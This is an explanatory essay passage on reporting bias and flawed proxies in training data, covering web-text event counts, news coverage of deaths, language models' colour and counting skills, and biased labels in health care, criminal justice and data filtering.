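Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in a Google collection based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, though everybody breathes thousands of times a day. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only 1.9 million. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". People wrote about somebody's eyes about 390 times as often as about somebody's spleen, which nearly everyone also has.

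For travel, the two researchers could compare the counts with official US figures for 2006. The last column of this table shows the number of mentions per crash.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79.7 million | 603,933 | 7,300 |

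People mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, but motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

The earlier formula for the recorded distribution fits this case with one change. A theft either enters the police database or does not, whereas people can write about a single plane crash thousands of times. The chance of entering the record therefore gives way to k(z), the average number of mentions that an event of kind z receives:

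D(z) = W(z) × k(z) / (the average of k over all events).

Plane crashes were about one in 54,000 of the crashes in the table, but they received 23% of the mentions. The comparison is rough because the web text covers many years and countries and includes some fiction. These problems apply to all three kinds of crash, so they cannot explain why one kind gets thousands of times as many mentions per event as another.

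Later processing can change the relative frequencies again. Gordon and Van Durme also used KNEXT, a program that extracts general statements from text. It extracted 41,215 statements that a person may breathe and only 16,890 that a person may murder somebody. The order flipped at least partly because KNEXT discards statements about murder that do not mention a victim, a grammatical rule unrelated to how common murder is.

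### Deaths in the news

News organizations have a particularly strong reason to prefer the unusual. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) measures the effect on coverage of causes of death in the United States in 2023. It covers 15 causes that account for 76% of deaths that year: the 12 leading ones plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. The death counts come from the CDC, except those for terrorism, which come from the Global Terrorism Index.

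To measure coverage, the researchers searched a news database for stories from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Acisu (2025) explains in a methods note that an article counted towards a cause only if it used words for that cause more than once. This excluded most obituaries that name an illness in passing.

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets differ in their politics, but their coverage was much more alike than it was like the death statistics. Acisu repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources, with similar results.

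The terrorism figure counts only American deaths, but the search also included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts. A ratio of 18,000 implies that terrorism took up about 12% of the newspaper's coverage of the 15 causes. If only one in a hundred of those articles concerned an attack in the United States, terrorism would still be overrepresented more than a hundredfold. The homicide figure also depends on the search terms, which included "assault" and "killing" and so covered more than murder.

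Our World in Data would like news coverage of deaths to be less skewed, but its main aim is to warn readers against using that coverage to judge how common things are. It does not argue that coverage should match how often people die of each cause. About 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a newspaper that covered deaths in proportion would print nearly the same story each morning and soon go out of business. Readers do seem to misjudge how common things are. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that crime had risen since the year before, though crime fell a lot over that period. The news may not be the only cause of that belief, but a model trained only on news articles would have no other source to correct it.

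Other genres would distort how common each cause of death appears in different ways. A collection of medical research would contain plenty about cancer and little about murder. Developers who mix genres therefore change the reporting bias in their data, but the mixture matches the world only if the distortions happen to cancel out.

### Can a model work out what nobody writes?

Text contains clues to facts that people leave unstated, and Gordon and Van Durme list several. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. A program that counts explicit statements misses these clues. A language model might pick them up, because it learns to predict words from the surrounding text.

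Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three models from 2018 and 2019. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the scores for different verbs with estimates, based on American statistics, of how often people do each thing in a lifetime. The models did better than raw text counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on others, including breathing. They also exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text counts did. Overall, the text counts were closer to the estimates. On a measure of the distance between two distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and the other two models 3.77.

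Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplify the bias in their training data. The amplification is less certain than the bias, because the text counts came from Google's web collection, while the models were trained on other texts. BERT, for example, was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. (Gordon and Van Durme describe a similar mistake in Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, which once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous because the only people it contained from that time were famous.) The language models are also trained to predict text, and "killed" can be a likely way for a sentence to continue even though people rarely kill.

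The colour of everyday objects makes a cleaner test, because people agree about it and rarely mention it. Shwartz and Choi hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT and RoBERTa predict them. The models were right 49% to 56% of the time before further training, and 68% to 70% after training on 1.2 million such sentences. But the answers counted as right came from Wikipedia, which describes bananas as green more often than any other colour. After the training, the large versions of both models ranked green first for "The banana is tasty". As with the theft forecasts, the test was drawn from the same record, so a model could score better by copying the record's mistakes.

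In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoided this problem by asking crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. The researchers then compared the ratings with text. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers gave a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. The first of Gordon and Van Durme's hypotheses predicts this difference.

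The language models that Paik and colleagues tested ranked colours more like the text counts than like the human ratings. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the counts and only 0.40 to 0.43 with the ratings. The researchers also trained a small program to read colours out of each model's internal representations. On objects left out of that training, the program's answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.64 for CLIP, which learns from images as well as captions, and 0.55 for the best text-only model. Paik and colleagues took these results as support for the view that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

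About a year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) overturned that conclusion in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, which tested much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same 521 objects. Picking each object's most frequent colour in Google's books gives the right answer for 36.3% of objects. The best of the earlier models scored 37.6%, and the largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 64.9%. On objects with a single typical colour, the largest versions of both GPT-3 and PaLM exceeded 80%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The other nine came from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was built.

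PaLM scored best when the prompt began with five worked examples. With these examples, the larger versions' answers moved away from the text counts and towards human judgement. Without them, the largest version got only 42.6% right, and its answers followed the text counts slightly more closely than those of the smaller versions. So the largest version had apparently learned both what colour bananas are and how people write about them. The examples may have helped by making clear which of the two the question was about.

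Liu and colleagues could not determine how the larger models learned the typical colours. The models may have learned from longer descriptions of a ripe banana, which the text counts exclude because they cover only a colour word directly before an object. The models may also have learned what "most" implies. The prompt asked about the colour of *most* bananas, and writers who mention a green banana seldom say that most bananas are green. In either case, the text contained information that a simple count missed.

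Colour may be an easy case, since each object has few typical colours and the answer seldom changes. Judging how likely an event is seems harder. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether five models gave the more plausible event a higher probability in 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always ranked the more plausible sentence higher in pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, with pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

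Reporting bias would produce this pattern. People write a great deal about unlikely events, which blurs the difference between likely and unlikely, but outside fiction they have no impossible events to write about. A simpler explanation could be that some unlikely events are hard to tell from likely ones. A boy tutoring a nanny is only a little odd, and some of the models' errors were on sentences that people also found ambiguous.

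### What captions leave out

Training on images as well as text gave CLIP access to colours that writers don't mention. But models of this kind learn what an image shows from its caption, and people who write captions also leave out the obvious. A fan at a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't say how many people are in the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that this habit leaves models with too little material to learn four skills: telling where things are, counting them, understanding "not", and judging what came before or after.

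They derive the four from Grice's rules. "A cat left of a dog" gives the cat an importance that "a cat and a dog" does not, and doesn't make clear whether "left" means the dog's left or the viewer's. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there are exactly six. People don't write that a photograph contains no parrots, or that the ball a boy is throwing in a photo will come down.

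To check this, Kamath and colleagues searched several sets of captions for particular words. The largest set was LAION-2B, with about two billion captioned web images. They searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" as spatial terms, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers read 100 hits of each kind in each set, worked out how many described something visible in the image, and scaled down their counts to match. In LAION-2B, 0.3% of captions contained a spatial term, but an estimated 0.1% used one to describe something visible in the image. The word "black" appears in 3.2%.

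The 0.1% covers only four phrases, so the true share of captions with any spatial information must be higher. Kamath and colleagues left out "on", for example, because captions mostly use it in phrases like "on sale". Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the skill is to learn. The researchers point out that black shoes and a black horse share a colour, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

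They then tested models on four sets of easy pictures, on which pairs of expert annotators scored 100%. The table gives the results for two models. ViT-H/14 is one of the larger models in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. OpenAI's o1 is a 2024 model whose training data are secret.

| | Estimated share of LAION-2B captions | Score from guessing | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
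| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 25% | 26% | 98% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 13% | 65% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 50% | 59% | 97% |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Each question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". Three were false because they negated an attribute the object had. A model that ignores "not" scores these three highest, so it nearly always picks a wrong caption.

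The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on a comparison of 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions. Errors in ordinary image recognition fall steeply as models and data grow, but errors on spatial relations and on "before" and "after" did not fall at all. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation, and the error rate on negation stayed at about 87%. A model whose data included captions translated from other languages did slightly better on negation and worse on the other three tests. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of every language omit this information, which is a lot to infer from one model.

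These results show that more captions of the same kind did not help this kind of model, but they don't show that the captions were the whole problem. CLIP learns by matching each image to its own caption among a batch of others, and it can usually do so from the main objects alone. If only one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, the model gains nothing from learning which animal is on the left. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this training method lets a model ignore words like "left" even when the captions include them. The scaling test therefore can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the method, and it includes no models that generate text, the type most people now use.

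### Asking for the missing words

If people omit information because nobody seems to need it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs from COCO, an older collection captioned by paid workers. New workers captioned the same photographs under one of four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 of the 100 captions contained spatial language, 23 counting, 2 negation and 2 language about before or after. Instructions from a newer dataset called PixMo, which asked for the number and position of objects, raised spatial language to 21 and counting to 43, but only 1 caption contained language about before or after. The researchers' own instructions asked for all four kinds of language, and 14 captions contained spatial language, 39 counting, 52 negation and 44 language about before or after.

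The workers could evidently express these things but mostly did so only when asked. Requiring longer captions made less difference. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, the share of captions with spatial language and counting roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions they collected contained negation or language about time. COCO is poor evidence of whether people mention time by default, though, because its workers were instructed not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The captions in LAION-2B are better evidence because people wrote them without any instructions.

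There is less evidence that better captions lead to better models. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large dataset with their instructions, so they further trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, on 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced, but the counting examples came from an existing set of questions and answers. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples, about 7% of which involved counting. The extra counting data thus added nearly four points, but the model still scored far below the people.

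Instructions also affect the captions written by language models, which developers increasingly use for this task. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote much of the data for LLaVA-1.5, under instructions to include counts and positions. It used words for these more often than COCO's human writers did, but often wrongly, for instance writing "left of" when the object was on the right. After Kamath and colleagues discounted such errors, 6.0% of the synthetic captions contained genuine counting, compared with 10.4% of COCO's.

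### Frontier models and easy pictures

Kamath and colleagues' own results limit the claim that "scale can't overcome pragmatics." Several models from 2024 scored above 95% on the spatial test, which shows that large models can acquire a skill that web captions hardly ever describe. But the companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't determine whether the improvement came from size, from data collected to fill these gaps, or from better training methods. The scores therefore don't refute the claim that size alone is insufficient.

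As of late 2026, the best models get most questions of this kind right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, some with images. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Several models missed a question that shows mugs of coffee and asks how many "do not have steam rising from them", which requires counting and negation.

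Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five slightly older models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy questions. This selection makes the high scores more impressive, but it also partly explains why the errors are concentrated in vision.

Selection matters even more for *HumanSightBench*, where scores are much lower. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that models already handled well. Even with three attempts per question, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of the total and 27.5% of the counting questions. Two years earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 92% on the counting test that Kamath and colleagues used, which asks models to count between two and ten objects in web photographs. Counting scores therefore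 depend heavily on the pictures, and neither figure measures how often models miscount things in daily life.

The other benchmark, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), has 17 kinds of visual puzzle, several of which involve counting shapes or regions. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. Elorian's blog post *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents selected examples, reports that three frontier models failed on every attempt to identify the edge from which a traveller had entered a painted landscape. They answered the lower left side, but the path leads back to the bottom edge.

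Frontier models still make mistakes on some pictures that people find easy, often when counting. These mistakes are compatible with reporting bias but are weak evidence for it, because a model can also miscount when its vision is not sharp enough or it loses its place. If scarcity in captions were the main cause, the scarcest skills should be the weakest. In LAION-2B, counting is about 17 times as common as spatial language, yet o1 and most of the other leading models that Kamath and colleagues tested did better on spatial relations than on counting. Negation fits the prediction better, since it is very scarce in captions and was the weakest skill of all those models. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text, which suggests that many of the remaining errors arise when the model takes in the picture, before any gap in its knowledge of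 what people leave unsaid could matter.

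## When the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one

A record can include every person and event and still be wrong about them, because the recorded value may not be the one the analyst wants to know. A hospital trying to learn who needs extra care has files of bills, and a judge trying to learn whether a defendant will commit another crime has files of arrests. Social scientists use the term construct for a quantity of interest that nobody can observe directly, and proxy for the recorded quantity used in its place.

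### From construct to column

Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, credit Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian with distinguishing a construct space, which holds the ideal information about people, from an observed space, which holds what somebody recorded. Inputs and outcomes each have both kinds of space. For an input, a lender wants to know how secure an applicant's income is, but records how long the applicant has held their present job. For the outcome, it wants to know who is able to repay, but records who missed a payment. The model learns only how the recorded inputs relate to the recorded outcomes, and the constructs may be related differently.

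If an input is mostly noise, the model predicts badly and its developers find out. Errors in the outcome column are harder to notice because, as with the theft forecasts, the test data contain them too.

Every proxy depends on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that developers should write them down and test them. Even measuring height requires some, such as whether shoes count and how to measure people who use wheelchairs. They also describe a British benefits system that measured monthly income by adding up the wages received in a rolling one-month period. If someone who earned £1,000 a month was paid on 30 March and 29 April, the system could add the two correctly recorded payments and conclude that the person earned £2,000 a month.

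Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing measurements for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which makes the score hard to believe in either year. A measurement is valid to the extent that it captures the right thing, and Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects.

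| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista in social status |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The cost of care reflects access to care as well as health |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low effectiveness score |
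| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Predicted care costs track race in an unexpected direction |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis | Do well-supported findings about the construct still appear? | Income is linked to health, but wealthy students with low incomes are an exception |
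| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools teach to the test |

### Even and uneven errors

Errors in measuring height with a sound ruler are mostly random, so they average out. But Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which both men and women overstated their height on dating websites, and men did so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would still exaggerate the difference in height between men and women.

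Measurement error is differential when its size or direction differs between groups. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, list it among the main criticisms of data practices in machine learning. Both people and instruments can cause it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood and vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin.

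For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a patient has a disease, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the true rate, s the chance that a true case goes down as a case, and c the chance that a non-case goes down as a non-case. Recorded cases are either true cases that the record caught or non-cases that it got wrong, so

recorded rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 20% of each group has a disease. In both groups, 95% of the healthy people are correctly recorded as healthy. But the disease is recorded for 90% of the sick people in the first group and 60% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned the symptoms from patients like those in the first.

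| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| True cases recorded as cases | 180 | 120 |
| Non-cases recorded as cases | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded rate | 22% | 16% |

The recorded rates differ by six points even though the true rates are the same. A recorded case is also less reliable in the second group, where 25% of recorded cases are healthy people, compared with 18% in the first. Uneven error can also hide a real difference. If 31% of the second group had the disease, its recorded rate would be about 22%, the same as the first group's. Nobody can tell from the recorded rates alone whether the groups really differ, so people who trust records will interpret the rates differently from people who assume that groups are alike.

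Error that is the same for everyone has a milder effect. Rearranging the formula gives

recorded rate = (1 − c) + p(s + c − 1).

If both groups have s = 90% and c = 95%, the last factor is 0.85, so true rates of 20% and 30% become 22% and 30.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. As long as the record is better than guessing (s + c is more than 1), error that is equal across groups makes differences between them look smaller but cannot create or reverse them.

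### Health spending and health need

A well-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped a large hospital choose patients for a program offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's health care costs the next year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone in the top 45%.

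Outside researchers seldom see both what such an algorithm predicts and what happens to the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. In predicting cost, the algorithm treated the two groups almost equally. Among patients with mid-range scores, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

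The score understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Comparing simple averages would have hidden this difference, because Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions and their care cost 12% more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

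All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes also matter. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Some of these causes are injustices in the world, and the bills record their effects accurately. The statistical bias arises only when somebody uses the bills to measure need.

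To estimate how many Black patients the program was missing, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' measured health, so it does not show what a new model could achieve. To test that, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of information, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

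| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the program's purpose is to save money. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

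Doctors' review corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients saw doctors less often for the same illness, they probably had more undiagnosed conditions, and the true gap in health would be wider than the study reported. The laboratory results help because they do not depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

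Researchers disagree about whether ordinary checks would have caught the problem. Jacobs and Wallach think so, since cost fails several of their tests. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. The positions are closer than they look, because cost measures use well but need poorly, and the result of a check depends on whether the evaluator has first stated which of them the program is about.

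Once someone suspects that the label is a poor stand-in, checking it may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could pick the least biased of the same three outcomes from 1,024 patient records. However, such a method can only pick a better outcome if the dataset contains one.

### Arrest and crime

Courts across the United States use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. One such tool, COMPAS, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition leaves out crimes that do not lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrests, and that this agreement could give false reassurance about all of them.

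How arrests misrepresent offending depends on the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them. Where police patrol also affects what later records contain. Many researchers have considered arrests for violent crime more trustworthy, because police have less discretion over them and the racial make-up of the people arrested roughly matches what victims report about their attackers.

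Fogliato and colleagues tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They found that, within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

Geography explains much of this result. Police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders solved fewer of these crimes by arrest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these agencies may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents with long experience of discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate. When they used a statistical model to separate the offender's race from the other circumstances of the crime, the direction of the association between race and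 arrest changed depending on which crimes they included. They conclude that a single number for the "effect" of race on arrest may be misleading.

Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of crime. A tool trained on arrests will therefore underestimate the risk from people whose offences seldom lead to arrest, and Fogliato and colleagues give sex offenders as an example. These rates probably overstate the share of all crimes that lead to arrest, because the data contain only incidents that police knew about.

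Uneven arrest rates distort a defendant's criminal history as well as the outcome. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates the number of crimes by dividing arrests by the arrest rate, meaning the share of crimes that lead to an arrest. Suppose two defendants have two arrests each. If police make an arrest for one in ten offences by people like the first and one in twenty by people like the second, the estimates are 20 and 40 offences. A study that compares defendants with equal arrest records may therefore be comparing people who offend at very different rates. The arrest rates have to come from outside the police files, and the paper takes them from national surveys of crime victims and drug use.

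Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use the weakness of arrest data to answer the common objection that fairness rules make predictions less accurate. That objection is about accuracy in predicting rearrest, and a model can get worse at predicting rearrest while getting better at predicting crime. This reasoning is sound, but they also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. They overlook victims' reports, which have errors of their own but do not depend on whether police arrested anyone.

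The disagreement affects how to correct arrest data. Assuming that arrests overstate reoffending by Black defendants would be reasonable for drug offences, but it could make the error worse for robbery and assault. COMPAS counts felonies and misdemeanors together, so the net direction of its error depends on the mix of offences.

### Labels that depend on somebody's judgement

Developers often pay people to label data, for example by marking which online comments are abusive. Each label is then a person's judgement, which can vary with who is being judged. This happens outside paid labelling too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that clinicians' circumstances and social context can shape the diagnoses they record, so that diagnosis rates differ between populations even where disease rates do not.

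A common safeguard is to have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 10% of harmless comments in standard English as abusive and 30% of harmless comments in a dialect they don't know well. If three annotators judge each comment and make their mistakes independently, the majority mislabels 2.8% of the standard comments and 21.6% of the dialect ones. Errors fall for both, but dialect comments go from being three times as likely as standard ones to be mislabeled to nearly eight times as likely. If the annotators share a misunderstanding of the dialect, their mistakes will coincide and voting will help even less.

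High agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their labels are right, because people with the same prejudice agree with each other. Hullman and colleagues add that keeping only the majority's answer discards how much the annotators disagreed, which later users might have taken as a warning. The same concerns apply when a language model does the judging, a practice that *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines using Jacobs and Wallach's aspects of validity.

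Past decisions can also serve as labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, analyse a decision maker who recognized only some of the qualified people in a disadvantaged group and recorded the rest as unqualified. In the formula above, s is below 100% for that group and c is 100%. Suppose s is 80%, and a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. An applicant from this group with a true chance of 60% has a chance of only 48% according to the data, so the lender rejects them. A member of this group needs a true chance of at least 62.5% to be accepted.

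Liao and Naghizadeh then asked what happens if the lender adopts a fairness rule but still learns from the faulty labels. A rule that accepts the same share of each group still works, because it does not use the labels. A rule that accepts the same share of qualified people in each group also works, because the decision maker overlooked qualified people at random with respect to their scores, so those still labeled qualified are typical of all qualified people. A rule that accepts the same share of unqualified people in each group fails, because the people labeled unqualified now include many who were qualified. The second rule depends on the errors being random, and would also fail if the decision maker had overlooked mainly qualified people with low scores.

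### What people say about themselves

*Representation Fidelity* concerns poor stand-ins among a decision system's inputs, whereas most of the earlier examples involved the outcome. Elstner and Potthast give the example of a bank that asks how long applicants have held their current job. The answer may predict repayment well in general but be a poor guide to someone who has just moved to a better job. They propose asking people to describe themselves in their own words and comparing the description with the decision system's record of them.

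The comparison looks for information the description adds to the file, information it omits, and contradictions between the two. The score counts only the additions, including cases where the description is more specific than the file. A higher "representation fidelity" score therefore means more is missing from the file, the opposite of what the name suggests.

Elstner and Potthast tried the method on a well-known German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants from the 1970s. One record lists a 21-year-old who wants a loan for "furniture/equipment", has been in a job for less than a year and has an overdrawn account. The matching letter says the applicant is a junior official on probation in the civil service, needs a computer for a part-time bookkeeping business, and overdrew the account by 175 marks to pay for a language course. A loan officer might well see this applicant differently after reading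 the letter.

Six language models, rather than real applicants, wrote all 30,000 letters in the collection, under instructions to invent plausible details. Two experts annotated 47 of the letters and found an average of about 24 additions per letter, but this count measures how much the models invented, not how much banks fail to record about real people. The annotators often differed over which words to mark, though they agreed fairly well when overlapping passages counted as a match. An automatic measure of the distance between file and letter correlated with the annotators' counts at no more than about 0.5.

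Using real letters would remove only the largest weakness. The count gives a fact about a pet parrot the same weight as a fact about a new job, so longer letters score higher. Applicants also have reason to make themselves look good, as people on dating websites do. A difference between the file and the letter is a reason to look into a case, and either may be wrong.

### Constructs without a true value

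All this assumes that there is a true value, which the record can get wrong. That is easy to accept for thefts, but harder for health need, teaching quality or abusiveness, which mean different things to different people. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested". Measurement can also change what it measures. Once a school judges its teachers by test scores, teachers start to teach to the test, and people may come to think of good teaching as whatever raises scores. If health need has no value apart from some way of measuring it, a critic could say that spending and chronic conditions are two definitions of need, and that neither is an error.

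The health-spending study holds up fairly well against this objection because its main finding does not rely on a single true measure of need. The researchers compared spending with diagnoses, blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, and on each measure Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Someone who rejects the finding would have to define need so that none of these measures matter, which would be odd for a program meant to help people manage their illnesses.

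The objection is stronger against claims about the exact size of the error. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health and that any of their three outcomes could be justified. Predicting avoidable costs gave a Black share of 21.0%, and predicting chronic conditions gave 26.7%. Choosing between them means deciding whether the program should mainly prevent emergencies or manage chronic illness, and more accurate records would not settle that choice. Both figures are well above the 14.1% from predicting total costs, so the direction of the error is much better established than its size.

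For labels such as "abusive", there may be nothing to measure beyond how people react. A developer can define the construct as the share of a stated population, such as the users of a website, who would find a comment abusive. That share has a true value, which the developer can estimate from a sample of those users. If the annotators come from a narrower group, the resulting error is a form of selection bias. Keeping only the majority's answer also discards the share the developer wanted to know.

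## How filtering and feedback change the record

A record can keep changing after it is made. Language model developers throw out most of the web text they collect. In policing and lending, decisions based on a record affect which cases enter it next. Models also now write some of the text that later models learn from.

### One bad word

Many large text collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of the web. One is C4, which Google used to train its T5 model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what C4's filters had removed. The April 2019 snapshot held 1.1 billion English documents. Simple rules, such as discarding documents with fewer than five sentences, cut these to 395 million. A filter then removed every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from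 suggesting them, which left 365 million documents.

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as the ones it kept. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

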